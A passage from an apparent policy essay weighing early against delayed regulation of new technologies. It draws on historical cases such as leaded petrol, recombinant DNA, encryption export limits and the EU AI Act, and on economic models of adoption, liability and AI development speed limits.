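| Social media | No clear date, but widespread by 2016 | From 2022, mostly outside the US | Slightly worse mental health on average, with larger harms disputed | Earlier access to services that people value |

A government that waits has to notice the harm, work out its cause and then make a rule that works. If these steps take n, c and r years, the technology does h of harm each year, and R is the damage that continues after the rule takes effect, then the harm from waiting is roughly

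D = h × (n + c + r) + R

People noticed steamboat explosions immediately, so n was close to zero. Finding the cause took about 20 years, and passing a good law took another 16. With leaded petrol, n and c together took about half a century, and h grew during that time as more people bought cars. R was also large, because the damage to children's brains lasts for life and the lead is still in the soil. Most of the internet's early harms were visible and R was small, so waiting did much less harm.

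Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI*, by the former telecommunications regulator Tom Wheeler, describes a pattern in which innovators make the rules until those rules begin to harm the public, and then government steps in. The pattern fits boilers, but with leaded petrol, the companies selling the product also controlled the research government needed to know when to step in. Cochrane's examples of looms, cars and aeroplanes involved mostly visible injuries, so we can learn little from them about slow or hidden harms.

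Governments don't need to restrict a product to shorten n and c. They can pay for independent research, as the Treasury did in 1830, or require companies to report accidents and share data. Voluntary reporting often disappoints. Many companies joined an American programme for sharing information about cyberattacks, but few contributed anything useful, according to CSIS. Aviation has done better, because airlines and manufacturers send their reports to a separate research organisation that removes names before circulating them. A rule of this kind would have cost Ethyl very little in 1926 if its petrol had been as safe as it claimed.

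## Do lawmakers know enough to write early rules?

An early rule helps only if the people who write it know enough to prevent some of the harm that waiting would cause. John Cochrane thinks they never do. In the 2024 essay that Sooran quotes, he writes that over centuries of innovation "nobody has ever foreseen the outcome". He asks whether a safety regulator in 1910 could have written the rule book for the Boeing 737 "without killing air travel in the process".

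In part of the essay, Cochrane replies to Daron Acemoglu, who had argued that new technologies have unforeseen effects and that people should therefore pay more attention to what innovation could do to their institutions. Cochrane draws the opposite conclusion in the passage that The Volokh Conspiracy reprinted, arguing that if nobody can foresee the effects, regulators can't do anything about them. He restated the case on the Cato Institute podcast in July 2026, saying that people can react to problems "in real time if and when they occur".

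The argument has four steps:

1. Lawmakers can't predict how a new technology will develop.
2. So they can't predict what harm it will do.
3. So their rules will miss the real dangers and block useful things.
4. Once a bad rule exists, they can't easily get rid of it.

Someone can accept that lawmakers can't predict the technology and still reject the rest.

### Predicting the technology

Forecasts of new technology are usually poor. Alfred Kahn, the economist who removed American airline price controls in the 1970s, was asked how airlines would develop afterwards. He replied that if he knew "the most efficient and rational arrangement" he could simply order it, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulating on the Technological Margin*. Companies do little better, as AT&T's forecast for mobile phones showed. Lichtenberg reports that even Anton Korinek, who helped organise the statement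 that Cochrane attacked, finds it "extraordinarily difficult to anticipate what will happen next" with AI.

The classic explanation is Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). An economy depends on facts scattered among millions of people, such as which machine is idle or which ship has room for more cargo. These facts change daily, so a central board could never collect them in time. Statistics can't capture them either, because a statistician has to lump together things that differ in ways that matter. But prices convey much of what people need to know. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people all over the world use less of it even if they don't know why it is scarce.

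Hayek was arguing against governments that wanted to plan a whole economy. The problem is worse with a new technology, because much of the knowledge lawmakers need doesn't exist yet. Nobody knows which uses of an invention people will value until they have tried some.

But Hayek also accepted that a group of well-chosen experts may have the best command of scientific knowledge, although someone still has to choose them. Whether a boiler will burst at a given pressure and whether lead damages the brain are scientific questions, which we can't answer by looking at prices. The price of leaded petrol in 1930 reflected what it cost to make and what drivers would pay for a smoother engine. It didn't reflect the damage to children, because neither Ethyl nor the drivers had to pay for that. Cochrane writes that planners never have the kind of information that prices convey. That is true, but market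 prices don't convey it for harm to third parties either. Hayek himself wrote in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that a government could ban poisonous substances or limit working hours without undermining competition, so long as the benefits exceeded the costs.

### Predicting the harm

New products often cause familiar kinds of harm. Edward Parson makes this point in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, which looks back over some forty years of environmental and safety regulation. He writes that "even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table", so scientists can often predict the effects of a factory's waste even when its product is new.

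Parson finds that regulators had much more trouble with other kinds of risk. Some harms arose in ways nobody had known were possible, as when chemists discovered in the 1970s that apparently harmless industrial gases could destroy the ozone layer. Others depend on how people behave, like the effect of smartphones on teenagers. Parson also counts AI among the "weakly defined" technologies, where one name covers many different activities, so a law can easily apply to the wrong ones.

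Some of the harms people fear from AI are therefore easier to predict than others. If a model helped criminals break into a hospital's computers, it would do a kind of damage that officials already know a lot about. The effect on jobs depends on choices that millions of employers haven't made yet, so Cochrane's scepticism is much better founded there. He told the Cato podcast that he worries more about "unknown unknowns" than about cyberattacks. Lawmakers can still write rules that help people notice such dangers sooner, though they can't write rules against a danger before anyone has identified it.

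Experts sometimes foresee the outcome, as Yandell Henderson did with leaded petrol in 1925. But other experts disagreed with him, and lawmakers have to decide whom to believe before the evidence is in. Cochrane lists several alarms he considers false, including the population bomb and the exhaustion of natural resources.

For a 2013 European Environment Agency report, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms and concluded that only four had led to unnecessary regulation. The true number may be higher, because both authors favour precaution and many of the other cases were still unresolved or had never led to a rule. Still, most of the cases that the critics had chosen as examples of overreaction were poor examples.

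### How much each kind of rule requires officials to know

Lawmakers who know little about a technology are more likely to get some kinds of rules wrong than others. A design mandate, which specifies what firms must build, requires far more foresight than a duty to report accidents.

| Rule | What officials must know beforehand | What they learn from it | How it fails if they know little |
|---|---|---|---|
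| Design mandate | Which design is best, now and for years to come | Very little about other designs | Everyone is stuck with a poor design |
| Approval | Which tests reveal danger, and what result is good enough | How each product performs in tests before sale | Good products wait while tests miss the real danger |
| Performance standard | Which result matters and how to measure it | Whether firms can reach the target, and at what cost | Firms hit the target and the harm continues elsewhere |
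| Incident reporting | Roughly what a serious incident looks like | What goes wrong in practice, and how often | Trivial reports pile up, or serious ones fall outside the definition |
| Disclosure | Which facts outsiders could use | What firms already know about their products | Firms publish documents that nobody can use |
| Liability | How to judge fault and trace the cause, but only after an accident | Details of the accidents that reach court | Courts judge badly, or the firm can't pay |

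Two events in British aviation in 1912 show the difference between banning a design and investigating an accident. After a series of fatal crashes, the War Office banned army pilots from flying monoplanes. It lifted the ban after five months, but historians often blame the ban for a lasting British prejudice against monoplanes, which later became the standard design. In the same year the Royal Aero Club, a private body, investigated a fatal crash at Brooklands and published its findings. Designers and pilots could learn from the findings, and the investigators didn't need a view about how future aircraft should be designed.

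Cochrane is right that a regulator in 1910 could not have written the rules for the 737. Trying to specify aircraft designs at that point would probably have done great damage, but investigating every crash would have started to build the experience on which the later rules depend.

Approval falls between these extremes, because officials have to choose the tests but don't have to design the product. For a new stent, doctors already knew which outcomes to measure. Approving a frontier AI model is harder, because the model has many uses and the tests for some of its dangers are still immature. Cochrane raises a different objection, that a regulator with the power to approve chatbots would soon use that power to censor them. He predicts that officials would begin by asking a model who won the 2020 election. This is a good argument against giving a regulator broad discretion over what models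 say, but a much weaker one against a narrow test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

Waiting for experience works only if somebody gathers evidence in the meantime, as the history of leaded petrol showed. Cochrane is doubtful about spending much more on research into what AI will do, calling it a matter "that nobody knows and nobody can know". He was talking about economists' forecasts, where his doubts are reasonable, but they don't apply to measuring harm that has already begun.

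### What firms know and keep to themselves

The companies that build frontier AI know more about it than any regulator does. On the podcast, Cochrane treats this as a reason not to regulate. Bankers know more about banking than officials do, he says, so they shape the rules, and the rules end up helping the banks. He suspects AI companies also want rules that help them, because they have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on models that a competitor could soon overtake.

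This is a real danger, particularly with licences and with technical rules that officials can't write without the industry's help. But customers know even less than officials, which weakens the case for leaving safety to the market. Reporting rules can narrow the knowledge gap.

Voluntary reporting often disappoints because the firm that reports a flaw bears the cost while other firms benefit. Suppose ten firms each find one serious flaw a year. Reporting it costs the firm $2 million in embarrassment and lost sales but saves each of the other nine $1 million, because they can check their own products for it. A firm that reports alone loses $2 million and gains nothing, so it keeps quiet. If a rule requires all ten to report, each loses $2 million but gains $9 million from the others' reports, leaving it $7 million better off.

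The example assumes that the regulator doesn't punish firms for what they report. If each report also brought a $10 million fine, firms would lose money by obeying and would try to hide their mistakes. American aviation deals with this by having pilots send reports to the space agency NASA instead of the regulator. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. Because such leniency can let careless people off, the programme excludes crimes and accidents.

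### Forecasts of what a rule will cost

The cost of regulating a technology, like its harms, depends on how the technology develops, because firms may find cheaper ways to comply. People who say that nobody can foresee the harms are often still quite sure about the cost.

In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson compared official cost forecasts with actual costs for 25 rules, mostly American ones on pollution and workplace safety. The forecast of total cost was too high for 12 rules and too low for six. Often it was too high because the rule reduced pollution less than officials expected, so they had probably overestimated the benefits too. In *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (2018), Morgenstern made 34 comparisons in nine case studies and found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits.

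Counting forecasts that were too high can make officials look more biased than they are. Imagine a rule with an 80% chance of costing $50 million and a 20% chance of costing $300 million. Its average cost is

0.8 × $50m + 0.2 × $300m = $100m

so $100 million is a fair forecast. Yet it will turn out too high four times out of five. If regulatory costs are usually moderate and occasionally enormous, an unbiased forecaster will produce a record much like the one that Harrington and colleagues found.

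The evidence is also narrow. *A Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2023) drew on 28 peer-reviewed studies, which together covered only 13 Environmental Protection Agency rules. Such studies measure what firms spend on compliance, such as the price of a filter, and leave out products that nobody developed because of the rule. They give some reason to doubt alarming forecasts of compliance costs, like those carmakers made in the 1970s, but provide almost no evidence about lost innovation.

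### Why both laws and technologies are hard to change

In 1980 the British writer David Collingridge described a dilemma that people on both sides of this dispute now cite. In his best-known version, he wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time people see the need, he added, change has become expensive, difficult and slow.

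Collingridge was writing about technologies. People build cities around cars and careers around social media, and then resist any attempt to change them. Opponents of early regulation argue that people also build around laws and then resist changing them. Both are right, so a government has to weigh the danger of being stuck with a bad law against the danger of being stuck with a harmful technology, and the dilemma doesn't show which is worse.

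Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that Collingridge advised governments to keep several options open and prefer decisions that are easy to correct, rather than give up on controlling technology. He distrusted projects with long lead times, high fixed costs and specialised infrastructure, because by the time anyone finds a mistake, there is too much to lose by changing course. He also warned against letting a few experts dominate a field, and Robert Kehoe's long control of research on lead became the standard example.

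His advice applies to laws too. If a rule has a probability p of being a mistake, does ℓ of damage a year when it is one, and takes T years to correct, the expected loss is

p × ℓ × T

If a mistaken rule costs $1 billion a year, a rule with a 60% chance of being wrong that officials can correct in two years has an expected loss of $1.2 billion. A rule with only a 20% chance of being wrong that takes ten years to correct has an expected loss of $2 billion. Lawmakers who know little can therefore limit the damage by making their rules easy to change. But this leaves firms less certain about what the rules will be, and frequent changes can be very expensive, as the nuclear industry found.

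The pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than law, makes correcting laws more urgent. Old laws end up governing things their drafters never imagined, while some new things aren't covered by any law. Dickinson argues that laws written for one technology are "bespoke but brittle", which is a strong argument against putting technical details in a statute but a weaker one for delay. If a legislature needs three years to pass a law and waits for proof of harm before it starts, the harm continues for another three years.

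### Recombinant DNA: strict rules that scientists later relaxed

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus that could cause tumours into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1974 he and other leading biologists asked scientists everywhere to suspend certain kinds of work. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how the work could resume.

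The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued guidelines in June 1976. Nobody knew how great the danger was, so the guidelines ranked experiments by how bad an accident could plausibly be. They required more secure laboratories for riskier work, and often bacteria that scientists had weakened so they could not survive outside the laboratory. The NIH banned a few kinds of experiment.

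The guidelines did slow some research. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard flew to Porton Down, a British military laboratory, because the guidelines required the highest level of containment for work with the human insulin gene. The experiment failed because rat DNA contaminated the samples. Genentech, a new company, and its academic partners instead built the gene from chemicals, a method that faced looser restrictions, and made human insulin that same year. The FDA approved it for sale in 1982.

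Meanwhile, NIH researchers tested the danger in a high-security laboratory by putting DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and exposing mice to them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed its guidelines at the start of 1979 and again over the next few years, until most experiments were exempt or needed only ordinary precautions.

The 1976 guidelines are the best example of an early rule that was written in ignorance and then corrected. They were easier to correct because an agency had issued them and could revise them by itself. Congress considered more than a dozen bills on the subject and passed none. If it had written the 1976 requirements into law, every relaxation might have needed another vote. It also helped that hardly anyone profited from keeping the rules strict.

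Most of the researchers depended on public money, so they had good reason to obey. Parson considers this control one of the main reasons governments have managed research risks fairly well. Frontier AI companies mostly spend private money, so funding agencies don't have the same control over them. Parson also doubts that the outcome proves the decision was wise. Scientists knew so little that letting the work go ahead may have been a gamble that happened to turn out well.

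### Encryption: a limit that computers overtook

The US government had treated strong encryption as a weapon since the Cold War, long before ordinary businesses had much use for it. When companies began to sell software that protected messages and payments online, they needed permission to export it. From 1992 they could get quick approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits.

A key of k bits has 2ᵏ possible values, so a 40-bit key has about a trillion, and an attacker can try them all. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a 40-bit key from Netscape's browser in eight days using idle computers. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, broke another 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

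Each extra bit doubles the work of breaking a key, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long as a 40-bit one. But if computers double in speed every 18 months, a key of any fixed length loses one bit's worth of protection in that time. From the beginning of 1997, the government let companies export 56-bit encryption if they promised to build in a way for officials to recover the keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke a 56-bit key in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The government removed most of the limits in January 2000.

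This policy left security flaws that were still there in 2015, when researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-strength keys.

Officials had plenty of warning that the export limits on encryption were a problem. In 1996 a National Research Council committee, in a study Congress had requested, recommended loosening them. The limits lasted almost four more years, largely because intelligence and law enforcement agencies valued the access that weak encryption gave them. The case is therefore better evidence that governments struggle to remove bad rules than that they can't recognise them. The export limits had stronger defenders inside the government than the DNA guidelines had, and the companies and researchers who knew most about the problem had little say.

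### The missing models in the EU's first draft

In his July 2026 reply to the economists' statement, which Axios printed, Cochrane wrote that pre-emptive state direction "is killing tech in Europe". Critics of early regulation mention the EU's AI Act more than any other law, and its drafting is a good test of lawmakers' foresight.

The European Commission's draft AI Act, published in April 2021, sorted AI systems by their intended use. It banned a few uses and imposed duties on others that could seriously affect someone's life, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. It had no rules for general-purpose models, which can write a poem, screen a CV or fix a computer program.

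Under that draft, a start-up that built a CV-screening tool on a large company's model would have been responsible for the tool's safety. The large company might have had no duties, although only it knew how it had trained the model. The member states' governments began discussing general-purpose systems in late 2021 and at first mostly proposed to exempt them. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to impose duties on the developers of such models, and in December negotiators agreed on separate rules for them, with extra duties for the most powerful models.

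The Commission failed to anticipate the most important development in the field, even though OpenAI had published GPT-3, a model that could already do many different tasks, almost a year before the draft appeared. The drafters mainly needed to notice what researchers were already using, and a regulator with more technical staff might well have done so.

The list of risky uses held up much better. Lawmakers kept most of it, probably because they already understood how an unfair decision about a job or a loan hurts people. This fits Parson's view that familiar harms are easier to regulate than unfamiliar technologies.

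The EU also corrected the omission before the law passed. The slow legislative process that critics complain about helped, because a faster legislature might have adopted the draft in 2022. But negotiators wrote the rules for general-purpose models under great pressure and with little experience to draw on. They left many details to a code of practice and gave the Commission power to update some technical criteria, which should make mistakes easier to fix.

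### Measuring a model by the computation used to train it

One of those criteria is the amount of computation used to train a model. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10²⁶ for reporting to the US government.

For the usual kind of language model, a rough estimate of the training computation C is

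C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) that it uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training text. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time.

| Model | N | D | C | Above the EU threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3 × 10²³ | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 4 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
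| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3 × 10²⁴ | No |

DeepSeek-V3 did better than Llama 3.1 on most of the tests DeepSeek published, despite using less than a tenth of the computation in training. Factors other than the amount of training matter a lot, so the threshold is an imperfect measure of how dangerous a model is.

The threshold also becomes outdated as methods improve. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI and their colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations could be matched with 10²⁵ after about 27 months (8 × log₂10). The halving time could plausibly be anywhere from five to 14 months, so the tenfold fall could take about one and a half to four years.

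Another difficulty appeared in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Such models do better when they use more computation for each answer, which a threshold based on training computation doesn't count. Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, which gives it some of the larger model's abilities with relatively little computation.

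The threshold also covers more and more ordinary models. When negotiators chose 10²⁵ in late 2023, only one or two known models exceeded it, but by mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30. A fixed threshold can therefore become both too strict for some developers and too lenient for others.

Defenders of the computation threshold wanted an easy way to decide which models deserve a closer look, and never thought that computation was a good measure of danger. For that purpose, it helps that a developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training begins, and that the threshold spares nearly all small firms. The EU also allows for errors. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold without a new law.

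The American threshold was even easier to remove. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued, which counts against the claim that early rules can't be removed. But the cause was a change of president, not new evidence about how well the threshold worked.

Testing a model's abilities would track the danger more closely than counting the operations used to train it. But testing requires a model to test and some agreement about which abilities are dangerous, whereas a developer can add up the computation during training.

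## When waiting is cheaper than acting early

Lawmakers who know little about a technology may learn more by waiting, but "waiting" can mean two opposite policies. A government can wait to regulate while firms release their products and officials watch what happens, as Cochrane wants. Or it can make firms wait to release their products, which requires regulating early. The people who signed a 2023 open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest experiments wanted this second kind of waiting.

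Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Delaying a law has option value because the government can still write a better one, and so does delaying a product, because the firm can still decide not to release it. A country usually can't delay both, because firms will release their products if no rule stops them. Option value is a reason to delay whichever step is harder to undo, provided that people learn something useful in the meantime.

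### Two opposite defaults

When nobody has good figures, people tend to fall back on a default, and the precautionary principle is the cautious one. In its mild form, which governments adopted at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for putting off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. In its strong form, nobody may release a new technology until they have shown that it is safe. The 2023 letter was close to the strong form. Its signatories wanted developers to build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable (quoted in Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026, *Technology Speed Limits*).

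Under the opposite default, "permissionless innovation", people may try out new technologies without asking, and the government steps in only if someone makes a strong case that serious harm will follow. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) quotes an interview in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expresses a version of this view. He accepts that the risks of AI are real but says that the only way to deal with them is "to ship product and learn".

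The defaults differ over who has to produce the evidence. When evidence is scarce, whoever has to produce it usually loses.

### A two-period example

Suppose a technology yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods but has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, releasing it causes harm once, and the government then withdraws it. Testing it for one period before release would reveal any danger.

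If a firm releases it now, people get 10 in the first period and have a 90% chance of another 10 in the second. Against that, there is a 10% chance of the harm, H:

10 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × H = 19 − 0.1H

If the firm tests first, people get nothing in the first period and have a 90% chance of getting 10 in the second. The expected value is 9, no matter how large the harm would have been.

| Harm if dangerous | Release now | Test first | Wait a period but learn nothing |
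|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| 100 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 200 | −1 | 9 | −10 |

Testing gives up 10 now to avoid an expected harm of 0.1 × H, so the two policies are equally good when H is 100. Permissionless innovation is better if H is 30, and precaution is better if H is 200.

If the test is useless (last column), waiting loses 9 compared with releasing now, whatever the harm. With a harm of 200, the best choice in that case is never to release the technology. A pause during which nobody investigates anything causes a loss and has no option value.

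The break-even harm is the benefit per period divided by the probability of danger. Someone who puts that probability at 10% will want to release the technology unless the harm is more than 100, while someone who puts it at 1% will want to release it unless the harm is more than 1,000. If the harm is between 100 and 1,000, they will reach opposite conclusions even if they agree on everything else. Real disagreements are wider than this tenfold gap. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites a survey of experts and forecasters on extreme risks from AI, in which the 25th and 75th percentiles differed by a factor of about 100.

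### Why faster growth can mean slower adoption

Daron Acemoglu, who signed the July statement, helped build the best-known formal case for going slowly. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one. The new technology improves faster, but it may be dangerous. If it is, a disaster will strike at some unknown date, and some of the industries that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. Every year without a disaster makes people more confident that there won't be one.

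An industry should adopt the new technology when

N − O > pλη × [O ÷ (ρ − g) + (d − 1)N ÷ (ρ − G)]

Here N and O are what the industry would produce this year with the new technology and the old one. The new technology is dangerous with probability p. If it is, disaster strikes at a yearly rate λ, and the chance that the industry then can't switch back is η. The yearly damage is d times the new technology's output. The discount rate is ρ, the old technology improves at rate g, and the new one improves at rate G.

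The left side is this year's gain from adopting the new technology, and the right side is the expected loss from being unable to return to the old one. In that case, the industry permanently loses the old technology's output, and society suffers damage greater than the value of what the new technology produces.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so the damage grows at the same rate as the output. At a 4% discount rate, net damage that starts at $1 a year has a present value of about $71 if it grows 2.6% a year, and $500 if it grows 3.8%. Faster growth also increases the technology's benefits, but a short delay postpones only a small part of them, whereas getting stuck with the technology brings all of the damage.

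In one example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% initial chance that the technology is dangerous, an average of 20 years before disaster strikes if it is, and damage of one to five times output. They also assume that half of the industries using it couldn't switch back. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%. Faster growth delays only the later stages of adoption. According to the formula, the first industries should adopt after about nine years at the higher growth rate and 18 at the lower one.

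These dates are not forecasts, and they depend heavily on the assumptions behind them. Part of the delay comes from assuming that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so adopting it at first gains nothing. The figure of almost 60 years also depends on a growth rate very close to the discount rate. If the discount rate is 5% instead of 4%, the formula gives about 32 years. The more robust conclusion is that a technology's promise is no reason to hurry if its dangers grow with its abilities and people can't easily give it up.

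The policy Acemoglu and Lensman suggest is also narrower than a general pause. In their model, firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage, and the industries where it is most profitable may be the ones where it does the most harm. The government could keep it out of the most dangerous industries until the risk is lower and let firms in other industries decide for themselves. Acemoglu and Lensman add that if regulation can prevent misuse, faster adoption may be best.

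### Learning by using the technology

In that model, people become more confident simply because time passes, even if hardly anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024) calls this "lab learning" in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* and asks what happens if the danger shows up only in real use.

If no laboratory test can find the danger in the two-period example, the choice is between releasing the technology and never using it. Releasing it is worth 19 − 0.1H, so it is the better choice whenever the harm, H, is below 190. If the harm is between 100 and 190, people should expect a loss in the first period, but release is still worthwhile because they learn whether the technology is safe to use in the second.

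Gans's condition for releasing a technology that the government can later withdraw is

p ≤ (1 + β)b ÷ (h + βb)

where p is the probability of danger, b is the benefit per period, h is the harm and β is the weight people put on the second period. With p at 10%, b at 10 and β at 1, it gives the same limit of 190. (The January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its own derivation leads to a plus.)

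If nobody can withdraw the technology, a dangerous one does its harm, H, in both periods, and releasing it now is worth 20 − 0.2H. If a laboratory test is available, testing first is then the better choice once H exceeds 55, compared with 100 when the technology can be withdrawn.

Gans compares the best amount of early adoption in each case with what would be best if nobody could learn anything:

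| How people learn | Adoption can be undone | Adoption can't be undone |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Adopt faster | Adopt more slowly if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm; otherwise faster or no change |
| In the laboratory | No change | Adopt more slowly if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm; otherwise no change |

So even people who think AI is probably beneficial should adopt it more slowly if adoption is hard to reverse, and people who think it probably isn't should sometimes allow a little use to learn more.

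Different AI products belong in different parts of this table. Before releasing a model, a company can test whether it helps people break into computers. How students will study after several years with an AI tutor depends on how they and their teachers adapt, so a company can't find that out in a laboratory. A company also can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, though it can switch off one that runs on its own computers.

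Gans's model also assumes that full adoption for one period reveals any danger with certainty. Learning through use is often harder than that, because someone has to collect the evidence first, as the history of leaded petrol showed.

### Trying a product on some people first

A firm can test a product with some users before releasing it to everyone. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group access to its Claude Mythos model to learn about the risks before a wider release. Guerreiro and colleagues say that when they first presented their model of such trials, many people thought it implausible that a company would hold back a product for this reason.

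The model has one developer and two periods. The developer can release its product to everyone at once or try it on m people. The chance that the trial produces useful information is

(m ÷ k)ᵃ

where k is the number of people needed to be sure of learning something, and a is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose k is one million and a is 0.5. A trial on 10,000 people then has a 10% chance of producing useful information, and a trial on 250,000 has a 50% chance. The first participants teach the most, so it is worth running some trial even when a full release looks like a bad bet.

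The best policy has two stages. If the expected harm is small enough, the regulator allows a full release immediately. Otherwise it limits the product to a trial of a set size, then approves or withdraws it. Riskier products therefore need approval before general sale, but unlike the strong precautionary principle, this policy doesn't require developers to prove safety before anyone may use them.

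A trial is useful only if the harm appears during the trial and the regulator can still withdraw the product afterwards. If a model helps criminals, that might become clear within weeks. Harm as slow to appear as that from leaded petrol would go undetected in almost any trial a firm would accept.

### Can liability do the job instead?

Opponents of early rules often want the courts to deal with harm after it happens. The best formal support for this comes from *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024), which models scientists choosing which of two competing technologies to improve when either may turn out to be harmful. It compares a ban on research, a ban on use, a tax on a technology known to be harmful, and liability for harm. In the model, a ban on research always does worse than a ban on use. A tax does at least as well as a ban on use, and liability does at least as well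 as a tax.

Bans do badly because a harmful technology may still improve enough to be worthwhile. Suppose one round of research makes a technology worth 10 and a second makes it worth 20, while its harm stays at 15. People are better off without it after the first round, but they gain 5 from it after the second. If the government bans it after the first round, nobody has a reason to do the second. A tax or liability discourages people from using the weak version but leaves scientists free to work on the better one.

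Liability can work better than a tax because it also covers dangers that nobody has confirmed. In the model, the government can tax a technology only if it knows the technology is harmful, so firms may switch to the rival technology without considering that it might also be harmful. Under liability, they take that risk into account because they expect to pay for any harm the rival causes.

The ranking depends on the size of the harm. If the harm in the example were 25, even the improved technology would do more damage than good, and Gans accepts that the case for a ban would then be much stronger. Most of the dispute over frontier AI is about harms that some people think could be this large, so the ranking doesn't settle it.

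Guerreiro and colleagues reach a different conclusion about liability because the developers in their model are more optimistic than the regulator. When everyone agrees about the risk, they also find that making developers pay for actual harm works perfectly. But in the two-period example, suppose the harm is 200 and the developer gets all the benefits and would have to pay for all the harm. If the developer puts the danger at 1%, it values releasing now at 17.9 and testing first at 9.9. It therefore releases the product now, although the regulator's figures value that choice at −1.

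A court could charge ten times the actual harm to offset the developer's optimism. But a developer who shared the regulator's view would then hold back products it should release. To set the right charge for each developer, the government would have to know what that developer believes, and developers would pretend to be worried if that lowered their bill. A limit on the number of users avoids this problem because it works whatever the developer believes.

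The weakness of this argument is that Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome by the regulator's estimate of the danger. If the developer's estimate of 1% is right, making the developer test first reduces the expected value from 17.9 to 9.9. They show how a regulator can get the result it wants, but that result is good for the public only if the regulator's estimate is more accurate than the developer's. They accept that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators and the two mostly agree about the risks.

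Bankruptcy weakens liability even if everyone agrees, because a firm can't pay more than it has. Guerreiro and colleagues find that liability fails in this case, but their trial-and-approval policy still works. In Gans's model, a cap on payments also distorts firms' choices, but liability remains at least as good as a tax. Neither model supports doing nothing until harm appears, because liability changes what firms do today only if they expect to be held liable.

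### Regulators who know less than firms

Cochrane's strongest point is that companies know more than regulators do. Koh and Sanguanmoo start from that problem in their two papers and still find a use for early limits.

In the 2024 model, a firm learns privately about a technology's dangers as it develops it, and nobody can undo the development. The regulator doesn't know what the firm will learn or how quickly. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy with the best worst-case result across every way the firm might learn. Under that policy, the firm pays a fixed fee to take part, pays nothing more up to a certain level of development, and can't go beyond that level.

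An example with invented figures shows why a limit helps. Suppose the public would want development to continue only if the chance of danger were below 5%, but the firm would continue at anything below 20%, because it gets more of the profit or suffers less of the harm. If the firm stops, it must think the danger is at least 20%, so the public would want it to stop too. The regulator can leave that decision to the firm, and a tax on each extra step would only distort it. If the firm continues, it might put the danger at 3% or at 15%, and the regulator can't tell which. With only a tax on each step, the firm could be just optimistic enough to continue in its own interest, and Koh and Sanguanmoo show that there is then no bound on how badly the public could do.

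A fixed limit would eventually block safe progress too. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that if the regulator also learns, the limit should move, but only in response to the regulator's own information. A firm that wants to continue will always report good news, so the government needs its own experts to move the limit well.

In the 2026 model, people learn both by expanding the technology and as time passes. The policy that does best in the worst case is now a speed limit, which caps how far the firm may expand in each period based on what the regulator has learned so far. A firm that expects important news soon may choose to expand more slowly than the cap allows, which benefits the public. The speed limit is also the only policy with this worst-case guarantee that the regulator would still want to follow later. This matters because firms may ignore a rule they expect the government to abandon.

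Neither paper shows how high the limit should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote in June 2026 that the 2023 call for a pause looked premature in hindsight, because further scaling had taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. That is some evidence that the risk was lower than the signatories feared, but it doesn't prove that carrying on was the right decision at the time. In the two-period example with a harm of 200, releasing now is a bad bet even though it turns out well nine times out of ten.

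### Where the models part company

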